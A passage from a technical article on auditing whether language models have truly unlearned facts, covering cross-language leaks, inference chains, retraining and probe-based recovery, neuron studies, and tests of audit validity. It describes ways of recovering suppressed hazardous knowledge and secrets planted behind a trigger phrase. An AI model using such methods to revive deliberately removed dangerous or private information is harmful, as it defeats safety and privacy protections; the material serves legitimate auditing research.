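After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. The two Hindi versions contain the same words, so the change of script alone caused the failure. After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. An auditor who tests only in the language of the forget set would miss all of these failures.

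Lizzo and Heck take the failures as evidence that the facts remain accessible through another language, but a low forget quality means only that the model differs from the retrained reference, and a model can differ because it is damaged. In their own results, for example, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general utility to zero, and its forget quality in English was about $10^{-22}$, a very clear failure. To find out whether the Hindi result is a leak, the auditor would have to read the Hindi replies or check whether the model favours the true answers more than the reference does.

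The method and its settings can matter at least as much as the language. In Lizzo and Heck's English test, NPO had a forget quality of 0.029 after removing 20 authors. Gupta and colleagues also used NPO to remove 20 authors, but from a smaller Llama model, and measured 0.942.

Lizzo and Heck also recommend that every claim of forgetting list the ways of asking that it covers. Such a list would help even with a weaker test. If a developer promised Orvik that her birthplace was gone, she could see whether the developer had ever asked the model for it in Norwegian.

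### Text that is close in meaning

All the questions so far have been about the target fact itself. Someone who wants a novel removed from a model may also expect the model to lose what it learned from the novel, such as its characters and plot. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) call removing this broader knowledge knowledge-level unlearning. Data-level unlearning only requires the model to match the retrained reference. They ask whether the usual measures of forgetting can detect when knowledge-level unlearning has failed.

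Their procedure makes new text from the forget set:

1. Train the original model on the forget set once more.
2. Rephrase each sentence of the forget set repeatedly, steering its embedding away from the original sentences.
3. Keep a sentence only if the extra training made it more probable, it is far from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set, and it still reads fluently.

The procedure might turn "Lena Orvik was born in Bergen" into a sentence about a novelist whose first home overlooked the Bryggen wharf, which is in Bergen. The new sentence shares few words with the old one but carries much of its information. If unlearning removed the knowledge, a measure of forgetting should give both sentences similar scores.

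Jia and colleagues tried this on 18 unlearned models, made by applying two methods (NPO and RMU) to three language models with three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and the WMDP biology texts). They scored each with seven measures. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores for the original and the derived text differed by more than half a standard deviation. In most of these cases, the derived text appeared less thoroughly forgotten.

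This shows that a score on the forget set does not carry over to related text, but it is weaker evidence that the model retained knowledge from the forget set. Training on a fantasy novel raises the probability of many sentences, including ones that could come from any fantasy novel. The models' retain set included other novels, so a model never trained on the target novel might also assign these sentences high probability.

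An earlier experiment in the paper has a similar problem. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve novels and their fan fiction, then made it unlearn one of the novels. A test that estimates whether a text was in the training data tended to rate the fan fiction as less forgotten the further it was from the novel. But if the model had trained on that fan fiction and the unlearning targeted only the novel, the test was right, because a reference model retrained without the novel would also have trained on the fan fiction.

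Jia and colleagues leave out comparisons with a retrained model because retraining a large language model is too expensive. But the novel came out after Llama's original training, so they could have made an affordable reference by fine-tuning the same model on everything except the novel. If the derived sentences scored the same on the reference as on the unlearned model, the unlearned model would have met the standard for data-level unlearning, but not for knowledge-level unlearning.

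### Recall, guessing or inference?

When an unlearned model answers "Bergen", it may be recalling the fact, guessing, or working the answer out from other facts. The question may also have given the answer away. Each possibility needs a different control.

#### When the question supplies the answer

One question in the study by Gupta and colleagues was how an author's LGBTQ+ identity has influenced his work. The model replied that he explores identity and inclusion through diverse characters, which the annotator counted as a partial leak. But the question already included the author's identity, and a model with no knowledge of him could have given much the same answer.

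Longer prompts are more likely to reveal the answer themselves. Related examples, like those in the audit by Chen and colleagues, can narrow down the answer, and a language model that writes adversarial prompts could include the fact in them. Gupta and colleagues reduced this second risk by having a model that had not been trained on TOFU write the prompts.

The auditor can search each prompt for the answer and for obvious clues, such as Grieg's name. A better control is to send the same prompt with an invented name. If the model also gives Bergen as the birthplace of "Marta Solvang", a novelist who appears in no training data, the answer comes from the prompt. This control takes only a few extra queries and no second model.

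#### When the model guesses

As an example of recovery, Gupta and colleagues show the SimNPO model answering that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that knew nothing about him would probably give the same answer. The reply also matches the reference answer word for word, but most models would use the same "X was born in Y" phrasing.

The control for guessing is the retrained reference, given the same prompts and graded by the same scorer. Suppose the unlearned model responds like the original model on a share $s$ of the questions and like the reference on the rest. If $o$, $u$ and $g$ are the recovery rates of the original, the unlearned model and the reference, then

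$$u = s\,o + (1-s)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{u-g}{o-g} .$$

For NPO, $u$ is 72.8% and $o$ is 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues report no value for $g$. If the reference had scored 20%, about 78% of the original model's advantage would have survived unlearning, but if it had scored 70%, only 16% would have. A model that has never seen the facts might score as high as 70% because the judge accepts some wrong answers and the model gets several chances at each question. The published figures don't show which value is closer to the reference's actual score.

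Facts from a model's original training usually have no reference, but the auditor can choose facts that are hard to guess or add an option for not knowing. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) turns each fact into a question with four possible answers and an "Unknown" option. It counts a fact as known only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence. It first calibrates the confidence, adjusting it so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

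This filters out many lucky guesses, but the auditor should still vary the position of "Unknown", since some unlearned models tend to pick the last option whatever it is. Unlearning can also change how well a model is calibrated.

#### When the model infers the fact

A model that has lost Orvik's birthplace may still have learned from another document that she was born in the same city as Edvard Grieg. It can combine this with Grieg's birthplace and answer "Bergen". By contrast, the two-step question in the table at the start of this section requires a model to use the target fact to get from Orvik to Grieg, unless it has memorised the sentence that links them.

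In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested facts together with related facts in a knowledge graph, an approach close to GONE's reasoning chains. A language model judged whether the target fact could still be inferred, and its judgments were close to those of human experts. The study found that related facts often made the target recoverable even when it seemed to be erased, and that facts the tested model held with low confidence were enough to substantially undermine unlearning.

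To separate inference from recall, the auditor lists each set of facts that implies the target and asks the model for every fact in it. If the model can no longer supply any complete set but still answers "Bergen", and the retrained reference doesn't, the model is probably recalling the birthplace. If it can supply a complete set, it could be inferring or recalling. The auditor can then compare it with the reference, which can infer the birthplace but was trained without the forgotten sentence. If both models answer "Bergen" equally often, inference and guessing are enough to explain the result.

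It is acceptable for the model to infer "Bergen" if the request was to remove a document, but if Orvik wants her birthplace kept private, an inferred answer harms her as much as a remembered one.

### Cutting the supporting facts

To prevent such inferences, the developer has to remove some of the supporting facts too. To choose them, Wang, Niu and colleagues propose searching for chains of facts that lead from the subject to the answer, and having a language model check that each chain implies the target. In one of their examples, Ron and Ginny Weasley can be inferred to be siblings because both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

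A chain fails if any one of its links is missing. They therefore define the model's confidence in a chain $P$ as its confidence in the weakest link:

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the calibrated confidence in the fact $t$. A target counts as deeply unlearned if the model's confidence in the target itself and in every supporting chain is at or below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the search finds two chains that lead to Orvik's birthplace:

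| Chain | Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Through Grieg | Orvik was born in the same city as Edvard Grieg | 0.60 |
| Through Grieg | Grieg was born in Bergen | 0.95 |
| Through the hospital | Orvik was born at Haukeland hospital | 0.70 |
| Through the hospital | Haukeland hospital is in Bergen | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both chains are open, since their weakest links are at 0.60 and 0.70. The developer has to remove at least one fact from each chain. Wang, Niu and colleagues weight each fact by the confidence in it and look for the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, known as a minimum cut. Here the minimum cut is the two facts about Orvik, with a total weight of 1.30. Removing the two facts about Bergen would also break both chains, but their total weight is 1.85.

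The result is sensible in this example because the model assigns higher confidence to Grieg's birthplace than to its connection to Orvik. But confidence doesn't measure whether a fact should be kept. If the model's confidence in Grieg's birthplace were only 0.55, the minimum cut would remove it, and everyone who asks about the composer would lose a harmless fact to protect one novelist's privacy. A developer can prevent this by assigning public facts a very high weight.

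Wang, Niu and colleagues compared three strategies on facts from Harry Potter, using models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. When only the target facts were removed, they could still be reliably inferred. Also removing every supporting fact severely damaged the models' general abilities. The minimum cut produced much deeper forgetting than removing the targets alone and avoided most of that damage.

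The evaluation counts a target as recoverable if the model still knows every link in a chain, whether or not it can put the links together. This may overstate what the model can infer, since a model can know both facts about Grieg and never connect them. But it is the right standard for a privacy request, because a user can ask two harmless questions and connect the answers without the model's help.

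The comparison also can't fully separate inference from recall. Unlearning extra facts about a person changes parts of the network that may still hold the target, which alone could make the target harder to recall. Unlearning an equal number of facts that are about the same person but don't support the target would show how much of the effect comes from breaking the inference chains.

The cut also applies only to chains that the search finds. The search follows named relations from one thing to the next for a limited number of steps, and it took about 80 seconds per target. It might find Grieg and the hospital, but it would probably miss clues such as the distances in a travel diary, because no single distance identifies Bergen.

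## Is the fact still stored inside the model?

Besides asking questions, anyone with a model's weights can train the model further, round the weights to fewer digits, or read the model's internal states as it processes a prompt. A developer who releases the weights to the public has to expect some users to try all of these.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would take for such attempts to find nothing. Imagine that Lena Orvik had been born in Oslo and that every training text said so. If unlearning removes her birthplace completely, the final weights should not be predictably different from the ones we have now. Formally, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$, and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

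$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess from everything else the model learned. Nobody can compute it for a real model, since there is no second world in which Orvik was born in Oslo, so auditors look for evidence that the information is still there.

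### Retraining on the forgotten facts

An obvious test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on part of the forget set and see how much comes back, but the model can also learn from the fine-tuning itself. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, the group that introduced leak@k, give an example in a second paper called *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (unrelated to the knowledge-graph study by Wei, Niu and colleagues). They measured how closely models continued MUSE's news articles word for word, before and after a short fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set.

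| Model | After unlearning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM (NPO with a change meant to resist retraining) | 0.0 | 41.3 |

The original model scored 56.3. GradDiff and SimNPO ended far above that, so at least part of their final scores must come from new learning. The same could be true of NPO and SAM, although their scores stayed below the original's.

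Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that someone who knows all but one still can't guess the last.
2. Split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
3. Make the model unlearn both groups.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Test it on $V$.

For example, the developer might remove the birthplaces of 100 novelists, including Orvik's. The auditor then fine-tunes the model on the birthplaces of 80 of the others and tests it on the remaining 20. Those 80 birthplaces can't teach the model that Orvik was born in Bergen. But if unlearning trained the model to withhold birthplaces in general, fine-tuning on the 80 may undo that for the 20 as well. If the model then gets more of the 20 right than it would by guessing, the additional birthplaces were still stored in its weights.

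Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. They used four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP, and randomly generated birthdays. To keep the facts independent, they removed related questions from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity parts, cutting 3,260 questions to 785. Most of the discarded questions probably didn't need to be removed. The model unlearned the facts as plain text, but the retraining and the test used multiple choice, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$.

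Their main measure is the recovery rate, the accuracy on $V$ of the unlearned model after retraining divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. Dividing accounts for what a model gains from practising the format. Among unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained questions, every recovery rate was above 88%. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this recovery. When they applied RMU to the event years so heavily that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten questions.

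The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions. A model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. The attacker also chose the learning rate and stopping point that scored best on $V$, which favours lucky runs. Deeb and Roger ran the procedure on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. Luck and selection can add several points, but they can't explain a return almost to the original level.

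### The birthday correction

After the paper's first versions, a conference reviewer found that some names in the birthday data appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger fixed the data and repeated the experiment. This time retraining did not bring the birthdays back, and they concluded that unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights.

The revised abstract therefore limits the 88% to facts learned during pretraining, and adds that tests on facts learned in later fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is. The birthdays were the only set of the four that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The revised abstract appears in the publication list of MATS, the research programme that supported the work.

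This is a problem for TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its invented authors. Fine-tuning makes it practical to retrain a reference model, but it may also make the facts easier to forget than those in a real request. If the model learned Orvik's birthplace from web pages during pretraining, a good result on TOFU is weaker evidence about her case than it looks.

Recovery may also fail because each fact is hidden separately. Training on $T$ undoes suppression that the facts share, but it may do nothing for a fact that is suppressed separately. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit and tried to create the problem deliberately in a model where they knew the location of the knowledge. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first 16 of its 32 layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the other 16, so the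 birthdays had to remain in the first half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide the facts person by person.

Accuracy fell to 32% on the forgotten birthdays and 72% on the retained ones. After retraining on $T$, accuracy was 92% on the held-out forgotten birthdays. So the test can find facts hidden one person at a time, at least in this artificial setting. However, the experiment appears to have used the uncorrected birthday data, and somebody should repeat it with the corrected data before relying on the figures.

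The result also depends on the retraining settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. Failing to recover a fact at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the model has unlearned it. It also helps to measure general accuracy before and after retraining. If the model improves at everything, some of the apparent recovery comes from repairing the damage that unlearning did to its ability to answer questions.

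This design doesn't work for every request. The ability to write computer code can't be split into independent halves, and a request about Orvik alone leaves no other forgotten facts to train on. To test a single fact, the developer would have to unlearn a group of comparable facts along with it in a test copy of the model, and even then the result would mostly be about the unlearning method rather than that fact.

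### What rounding the weights can reveal

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Yoon and colleagues list this among the changes that have brought back seemingly lost content. Rounding the weights has a big advantage over retraining as a test, because the auditor doesn't show the model any text from which it could learn the answer.

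Suppose an unlearning method moves each weight by 0.001, and the compressed format can only store multiples of 0.02. If the original weights are spread evenly between these multiples, about 95% of them round to the same value before and after unlearning. The other 5% cross a rounding boundary, so their rounded values differ by 0.02. The average change per weight is about the same, but it now comes from a few large jumps instead of many small shifts, and the edit may no longer suppress "Bergen".

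The auditor should round the original model and the retrained reference in the same way. The rounded original shows how much knowledge the compressed format can express, and the rounded reference shows how often a model answers "Bergen" without having been trained on the fact. If the fact does not return in the edited model, this shows only that the edit was large enough to survive that particular rounding. A developer can pass this test by making bigger changes to the weights, whether or not those changes remove the fact.

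Rounding also affects the guarantee for retained text. The matrix-level bound covers the update $AP$, but the difference between the two rounded matrices also contains rounding errors, which generally have an effect inside the retain subspace. If a developer proves the bound and then compresses the model for release, the proof doesn't cover the released model.

### Reading the hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from the internal states of a larger one. An auditor might record the larger model's state at the end of "Where was Lena Orvik born?", repeat this for many other people, and train a classifier to predict each person's city of birth from these states.

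Simple probes can miss facts that the model still stores. A linear classifier detects only linear traces, and LEACE's guarantee has the same limit. Probes also measure only the activations that a prompt produces, so the weights can hold a fact that never appears in the activations the auditor examines. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on models unlearned with RMU don't reach high accuracy, yet adversarial prompts still extract knowledge from the same models.

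Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore built probes that generate text. A language model ends with a matrix, the decoder, that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. They gave each layer its own copy of this decoder and kept the rest of the network fixed. They trained each copy to produce the answers to 80% of the forget questions from its layer's hidden states, then tested it on the other 20%.

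On TOFU, models unlearned with almost every method leaked more from their hidden states than from their answers. For several methods, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the text of the MUSE news articles, but probes recovered a significant amount of it from many layers. On questions about the news, probes in the last layers scored higher than the models' own answers for every method. One question asked in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe at layer 28 of each model produced the correct year, 2005.

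RMU's result on WMDP's biology questions is perhaps the most useful for auditors. Multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2% after RMU, compared with 42.5% after NPO and 41.6% after SimNPO, and RMU had also done well under the linear probes in the original WMDP paper. But RMU leaked considerably more than the other two under probes that write text, so an auditor who had used only the earlier tests would have wrongly chosen it as the safest method.

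#### Did the probe find the fact or learn it?

The paper takes these results as evidence that the models keep the knowledge and merely don't express it. It supports this with a theorem about the decoder. Let $v$ be a direction in the hidden state such that moving along it raises every token's score by nearly the same amount. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the output hardly changes. Let $S$ be the answer, $R$ the hidden state, $C$ the prompt and $Z$ the next token. Under certain assumptions about noise,

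$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given answer, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely that average varies between answers, $\tau^2$ is the noise along $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is how unevenly $v$ moves the scores. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no information about the answer reaches the output through $v$, no matter how much of it the state contains.

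The theorem shows that a silent decoder and an informative state can coexist, but not that unlearning produces such models. More importantly, $I(S; R)$ is a different quantity from the one in Deeb and Roger's definition. Unlearning depends on whether the weights depend on the fact, and $I(S; R)$ can be large even when they don't. Once the weights are fixed, the model computes the hidden state from the prompt, so the state can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does, but the prompt may contain a lot. A network with random weights produces different states for "Lena Orvik" and "Henrik Ibsen", and anyone with a list of birthplaces could match each state to the right city. The state is then informative about Bergen even though the network has learned nothing.

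A probe can memorise the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. A decoder that maps the 4,096-number states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, which leaves a lot of room to memorise 80 answers. Even a linear classifier can fit any labels perfectly when it has more input features than examples and the examples are linearly independent.

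Reisizadeh and colleagues tested on held-out questions, which rules out plain memorisation. But their held-out questions are not independent of the training questions in Deeb and Roger's sense. A random split puts most of the authors TOFU describes in both parts, so a probe that has learned an author's country and genre from some answers can guess at others. The stag party example has a similar weakness. Newspapers widely reported that Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that never read the article could still work out the year.

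Several controls would help to separate these possibilities:

- **Independent facts.** Train the probe on some people and test it on others, with no clues shared between them.
- **The retrained reference.** Train the same kind of probe on its states. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of retained knowledge.
- **An early layer.** A probe at the first layer receives the same question, but the network has done almost no work on it yet. If it does as well as one at layer 28, the probe is supplying the answers.
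- **Shuffled answers.** If the probe can also fit answers assigned to the wrong questions, its score on training questions means nothing.

The reference matters most, and comparing against the original model and the unlearned model's own answers doesn't replace it. In the news experiment, each score is based on about 20 held-out items, so one question can change it by up to five points.

### When the model itself uses the information

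A probe that passes all these controls shows that information about Bergen can be decoded from the state, but not that the model uses it. The direction that carries the information might have no effect on later layers, or something else in the state might outweigh it. To test whether the model uses the information, an auditor has to change something inside the network and see whether the model's own answer changes.

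In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in publicly available unlearned models with those in the same models before unlearning. A neuron's activation is one entry of the key $k$, and the neuron adds the matching column of $W$, multiplied by that entry, to the state. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

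Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the study covered 23 unlearned models and the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual test, in which a model picks a letter, accuracy had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each option. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most questions the original model had answered correctly.

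That score is suggestive, but it should be compared, as usual, with that of a model that never learned the material. The right option is sometimes the most natural phrase on the list, and such questions are especially likely to be among those the original model got right. The 23 models also include several versions of some methods, so 14 of 23 isn't the share of methods that fail.

The interventions are much stronger evidence. Infobae reports that in the methods that do best on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity than before unlearning, while staying weak on other text. This adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer, much as a hidden trigger would. It also reports that in gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring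 a small group of altered neurons brought lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), adds that the group consisted of a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000. But the restored neurons might contain the facts themselves, since their old values come from the original model. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because those neurons may not have stored the facts.

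Another experiment in the same report avoids the objection. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT (the original name of RMU), Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction. The right answer then ranked first on between 72% and 84% of questions, up from between 32% and 47%. Because they removed the same direction for every question, the change couldn't have supplied the right choice among four options on hundreds of different questions, so that information must have come from the network itself.

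These figures also suggest that 14 is an undercount. The K-FADE and CUT models rank the right answer first on 32% to 47% of questions, which is less than "most" of them. If both results use the same questions, these models would be among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, even though a single correction was enough to show that they hadn't.

Ranking the right option first is far from helping someone carry out an attack, and the study did not test whether the model could give such help, as Infobae notes. But Orvik's secret is one word, so if a model ranks "Bergen" above every other city, anyone who can read its probabilities can learn the secret.

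### Can training against the tests remove more?

The corrected birthday experiment remains the clearest sign in this work that unlearning can remove some information from a model. Other researchers have tried to achieve removal by changing the unlearning methods.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which trains the model and a set of probes against each other. The probes learn to read the forget set from several layers, and the model learns to make them fail while keeping its performance on retained text. After the short fine-tuning on forgotten news articles, PARS scored 26.8 on word-for-word reproduction, compared with 41.3 for SAM, the baseline built to resist such retraining. On questions about the news, PARS scored 45.3 and SAM scored 50.1.

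This is a real improvement, but smaller than the paper claims. The paper reports that PARS reduced the two scores by 61% and 19% relative to SAM, but the reductions calculated from its table are 35% and 10%. On TOFU, where the introduction claims perfect forgetting, the table shows an entailment score of 13.0 for PARS and 26.7 for the original model. Further fine-tuning raised the PARS score to 20.4, the score that plain NPO reached. A model trained to defeat one kind of probe will do well when tested with that kind, so an auditor should use a different kind.

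Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, describe a method that looks for features in a model's parameters that belong to a concept and removes them. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it lowered accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7% and improved robustness by up to 38% over leading methods. Both figures are best cases, and a method can be much more robust than its rivals without removing everything. Still, these results and the birthdays are a reason not to conclude that removal is impossible. Inc. Russia rightly makes the same point about the Anthropic study, whose results apply only to the models and methods it examined.

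Shone and Dunlap are more pessimistic about knowledge that is closely connected to other knowledge. According to Infobae, they think a trained model may never be able to forget all the cybersecurity knowledge outside the list of texts to be removed, and that developers would do better to keep such knowledge separate from the start of training. Anthropic has an experimental method for this, GRAM, but has not yet tried it on practical tasks or at the scale of its largest models. The company warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or training-data filtering to separate them cleanly.

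## How can the audit itself be checked?

An auditor can check an audit for faults by first running it on models for which the correct verdict is known. Several tests in the earlier sections had faults: a judge model gave a false reply a high leakage score, a probe could learn answers that the model no longer held, and a benchmark penalised models for retaining facts they were supposed to keep.

To check an audit of whether a model has unlearned Lena Orvik's birthplace, the auditor needs at least three models for which the correct result is known. The audit must fail the original model, which outputs the fact, and pass the retrained reference, which was trained without it. The audit must also fail a third model, in which the auditor has hidden the fact without removing it, for example by training an add-on that makes the model refuse to answer.

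An audit that fails every model wrongly fails the reference, and one that passes every model wrongly passes the original. An audit that only looks for "Bergen" in the reply to one question judges both of these models correctly, so only testing it on the third model shows that the audit can't tell hiding from removal.

*OpenUnlearning* similarly checked measures of forgetting on models for which the correct result was known, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) did the same for models that process both images and text. But a measure that works across many models can still fail in a particular audit, because the result also depends on the data and the comparison group.

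### A retrained model that failed the test

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) accept a test only if the retrained reference passes it. They studied membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a record was in its training data. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records from either ArxivMIA (scientific abstracts) or BookMIA (book excerpts). The forget set was 200 of these records, and they trained the reference on the other 800.

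Gulati and Wunder's test divides the model's loss on each record by the base model's loss to adjust for the text's difficulty. It then compares the forgotten records with records that were never in the fine-tuning data, using the AUC, which is the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. At an AUC of 0.5, the scores do not distinguish the groups, and developers often take this as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder require the reference to have an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

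| Records | Llama reference | Qwen reference |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

The reference models had never trained on the forgotten excerpts, so their low BookMIA scores can't indicate a failure to forget. The choice of comparison excerpts probably caused the low scores. BookMIA sorts its excerpts by whether the base model probably saw them in pretraining. The forgotten excerpts came from the "probably seen" pool and the comparison excerpts from the other pool, so the test partly measured a difference between two collections of books. When Gulati and Wunder took both sets from the same pool as the forgotten excerpts, the Qwen reference model's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this only after seeing the first result, and only for Qwen, so it explains one case and doesn't discredit BookMIA in general.

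Testing the base model would not have revealed the problem, because its score on BookMIA was about 0.460. The mismatch appeared only after fine-tuning on the retained excerpts, which presumably made the rest of their pool easier to predict. An auditor could make the same mistake with Orvik by comparing her sentence with sentences about Portuguese chemists. If the retained data contain many Norwegian novelists, even the reference will predict her sentence more easily than theirs.

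A model can also reach an AUC of 0.5 because it is badly damaged. Gulati and Wunder therefore add further requirements:

- the loss on forgotten records must rise at least half as much as it does under retraining;
- the loss on retained records must move by no more than a fifth of that amount;
- perplexity on retained and held-out text must rise by no more than 10%.

At four of the seven strengths tested, models trained with gradient ascent combined with training on retained text would have passed an audit that used only a membership test. Their average AUC was within the accepted range, but their perplexity on retained text was between 13 and 49 million times its original value.

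Other controls measured how much the loss changes when nothing is deleted. Repeating the original training with new random choices barely changed it. A routine update on 200 new records raised the loss on the ArxivMIA forget set by 13% of the change that retraining produced. If a developer reports a rise of 10% of that change, a routine update could therefore explain it.

On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained reference met every requirement in all three runs, while no tested setting of the three unlearning methods did. One setting met the loss and perplexity thresholds on average, but only one of its three models met both. Because averages can hide failures in individual models, the auditor should apply every test to the exact model the developer will release. The study used small models and low-rank fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the three methods fail in general.

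### Criteria that the reference could not meet

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested their own criteria on retrained models and found that most of the criteria didn't work. They taught nine small models four invented facts to forget and four to keep, using five random seeds per model. Each of the 45 resulting cases had a reference model that had learned only the facts to keep.

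Each unlearned model had to have a loss of at most 0.5 on the retained facts. After being taught the forgotten facts again, it also had to end up close to the original model, because suppression is expected to leave lasting damage. A separate screen checked for remaining knowledge of the forgotten facts.

The reference met all of these criteria in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts, met the loss threshold in only 4 cases, and its median loss was 1.20. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models had passed, but this is not strong evidence against the methods because the reference fails too. Yang and Yeung dropped the fixed thresholds.

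The screen worked much better. It measures how far the probability of each forgotten fact has moved from its value in the base model, and compares this shift with the shift for 16 invented facts that no model has learned. It rejects a model if the forgotten facts are clearly easier for the model than the invented ones. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

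With only four invented facts, the screen could not reject any model, however much the model remembered. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight facts rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. The screen tested up to 20 unlearned models at once, and the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of at most 1/400. It rejected none of the 820 models. With 16 invented facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498. An auditor could have found the problem by running the four-fact version on the original model.

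Retraining also involves chance, so two references will differ. Yang and Yeung retrained one model from each family three times and compared the log-probabilities of individual facts. The 90th percentile of the gap ranged from 0.82 to 2.92, depending on the family. A gap of 2.92 means that one probability is about 19 times the other. A threshold much tighter than this variation could fail a good reference.

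When new thresholds were based on how much results varied between retraining runs, 38 of the 820 models passed. But 29 of these came from the Qwen family, where retraining varied the most and the thresholds were therefore the loosest. Only 4 passed when the strictest family's threshold was applied to all models. The auditor should train several reference models and report how much they differ, because noisy retraining makes the audit easier to pass.

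The controls also need questions worded differently from those used in training. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the training wordings, but on reworded questions they still assigned the supposedly forgotten facts roughly 17 times the probability of facts they had never learned.

Invented facts can't always replace a missing reference model. On TOFU, the screen rejected every unlearned model because even the reference model could partly infer the removed answers, and it predicted them much more easily than the invented ones. Orvik's birthplace has the same problem if the retained data describe her as a Norwegian who writes about a western port.

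### Catching a fact that someone kept on purpose

Yang and Yeung also built models that hid the forgotten facts. In one, they lowered the scores of the answer tokens by 10 and left the original model otherwise unchanged. The screen accepted this model in 28 of 45 cases because it only rejects models that give the forgotten facts too high a probability. All their tests of output probabilities combined still accepted it in 12 cases. They note that such a model relearns the facts instantly, so a retraining test would expose it.

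Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, planted two secrets in each of two language models with about 1.5 billion parameters. One secret appeared in an ordinary document, and the other appeared only after an unrelated special phrase. They then made the models unlearn the documents that a data owner would ask to delete, until both secrets counted as forgotten under a standard check for word-for-word memorisation.

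| Model and method | Ordinary secret recovered | Other secret recovered with the special phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 2% | 81% |
| Pythia, GradDiff | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, NPO | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen, GradDiff | 8% | 100% |

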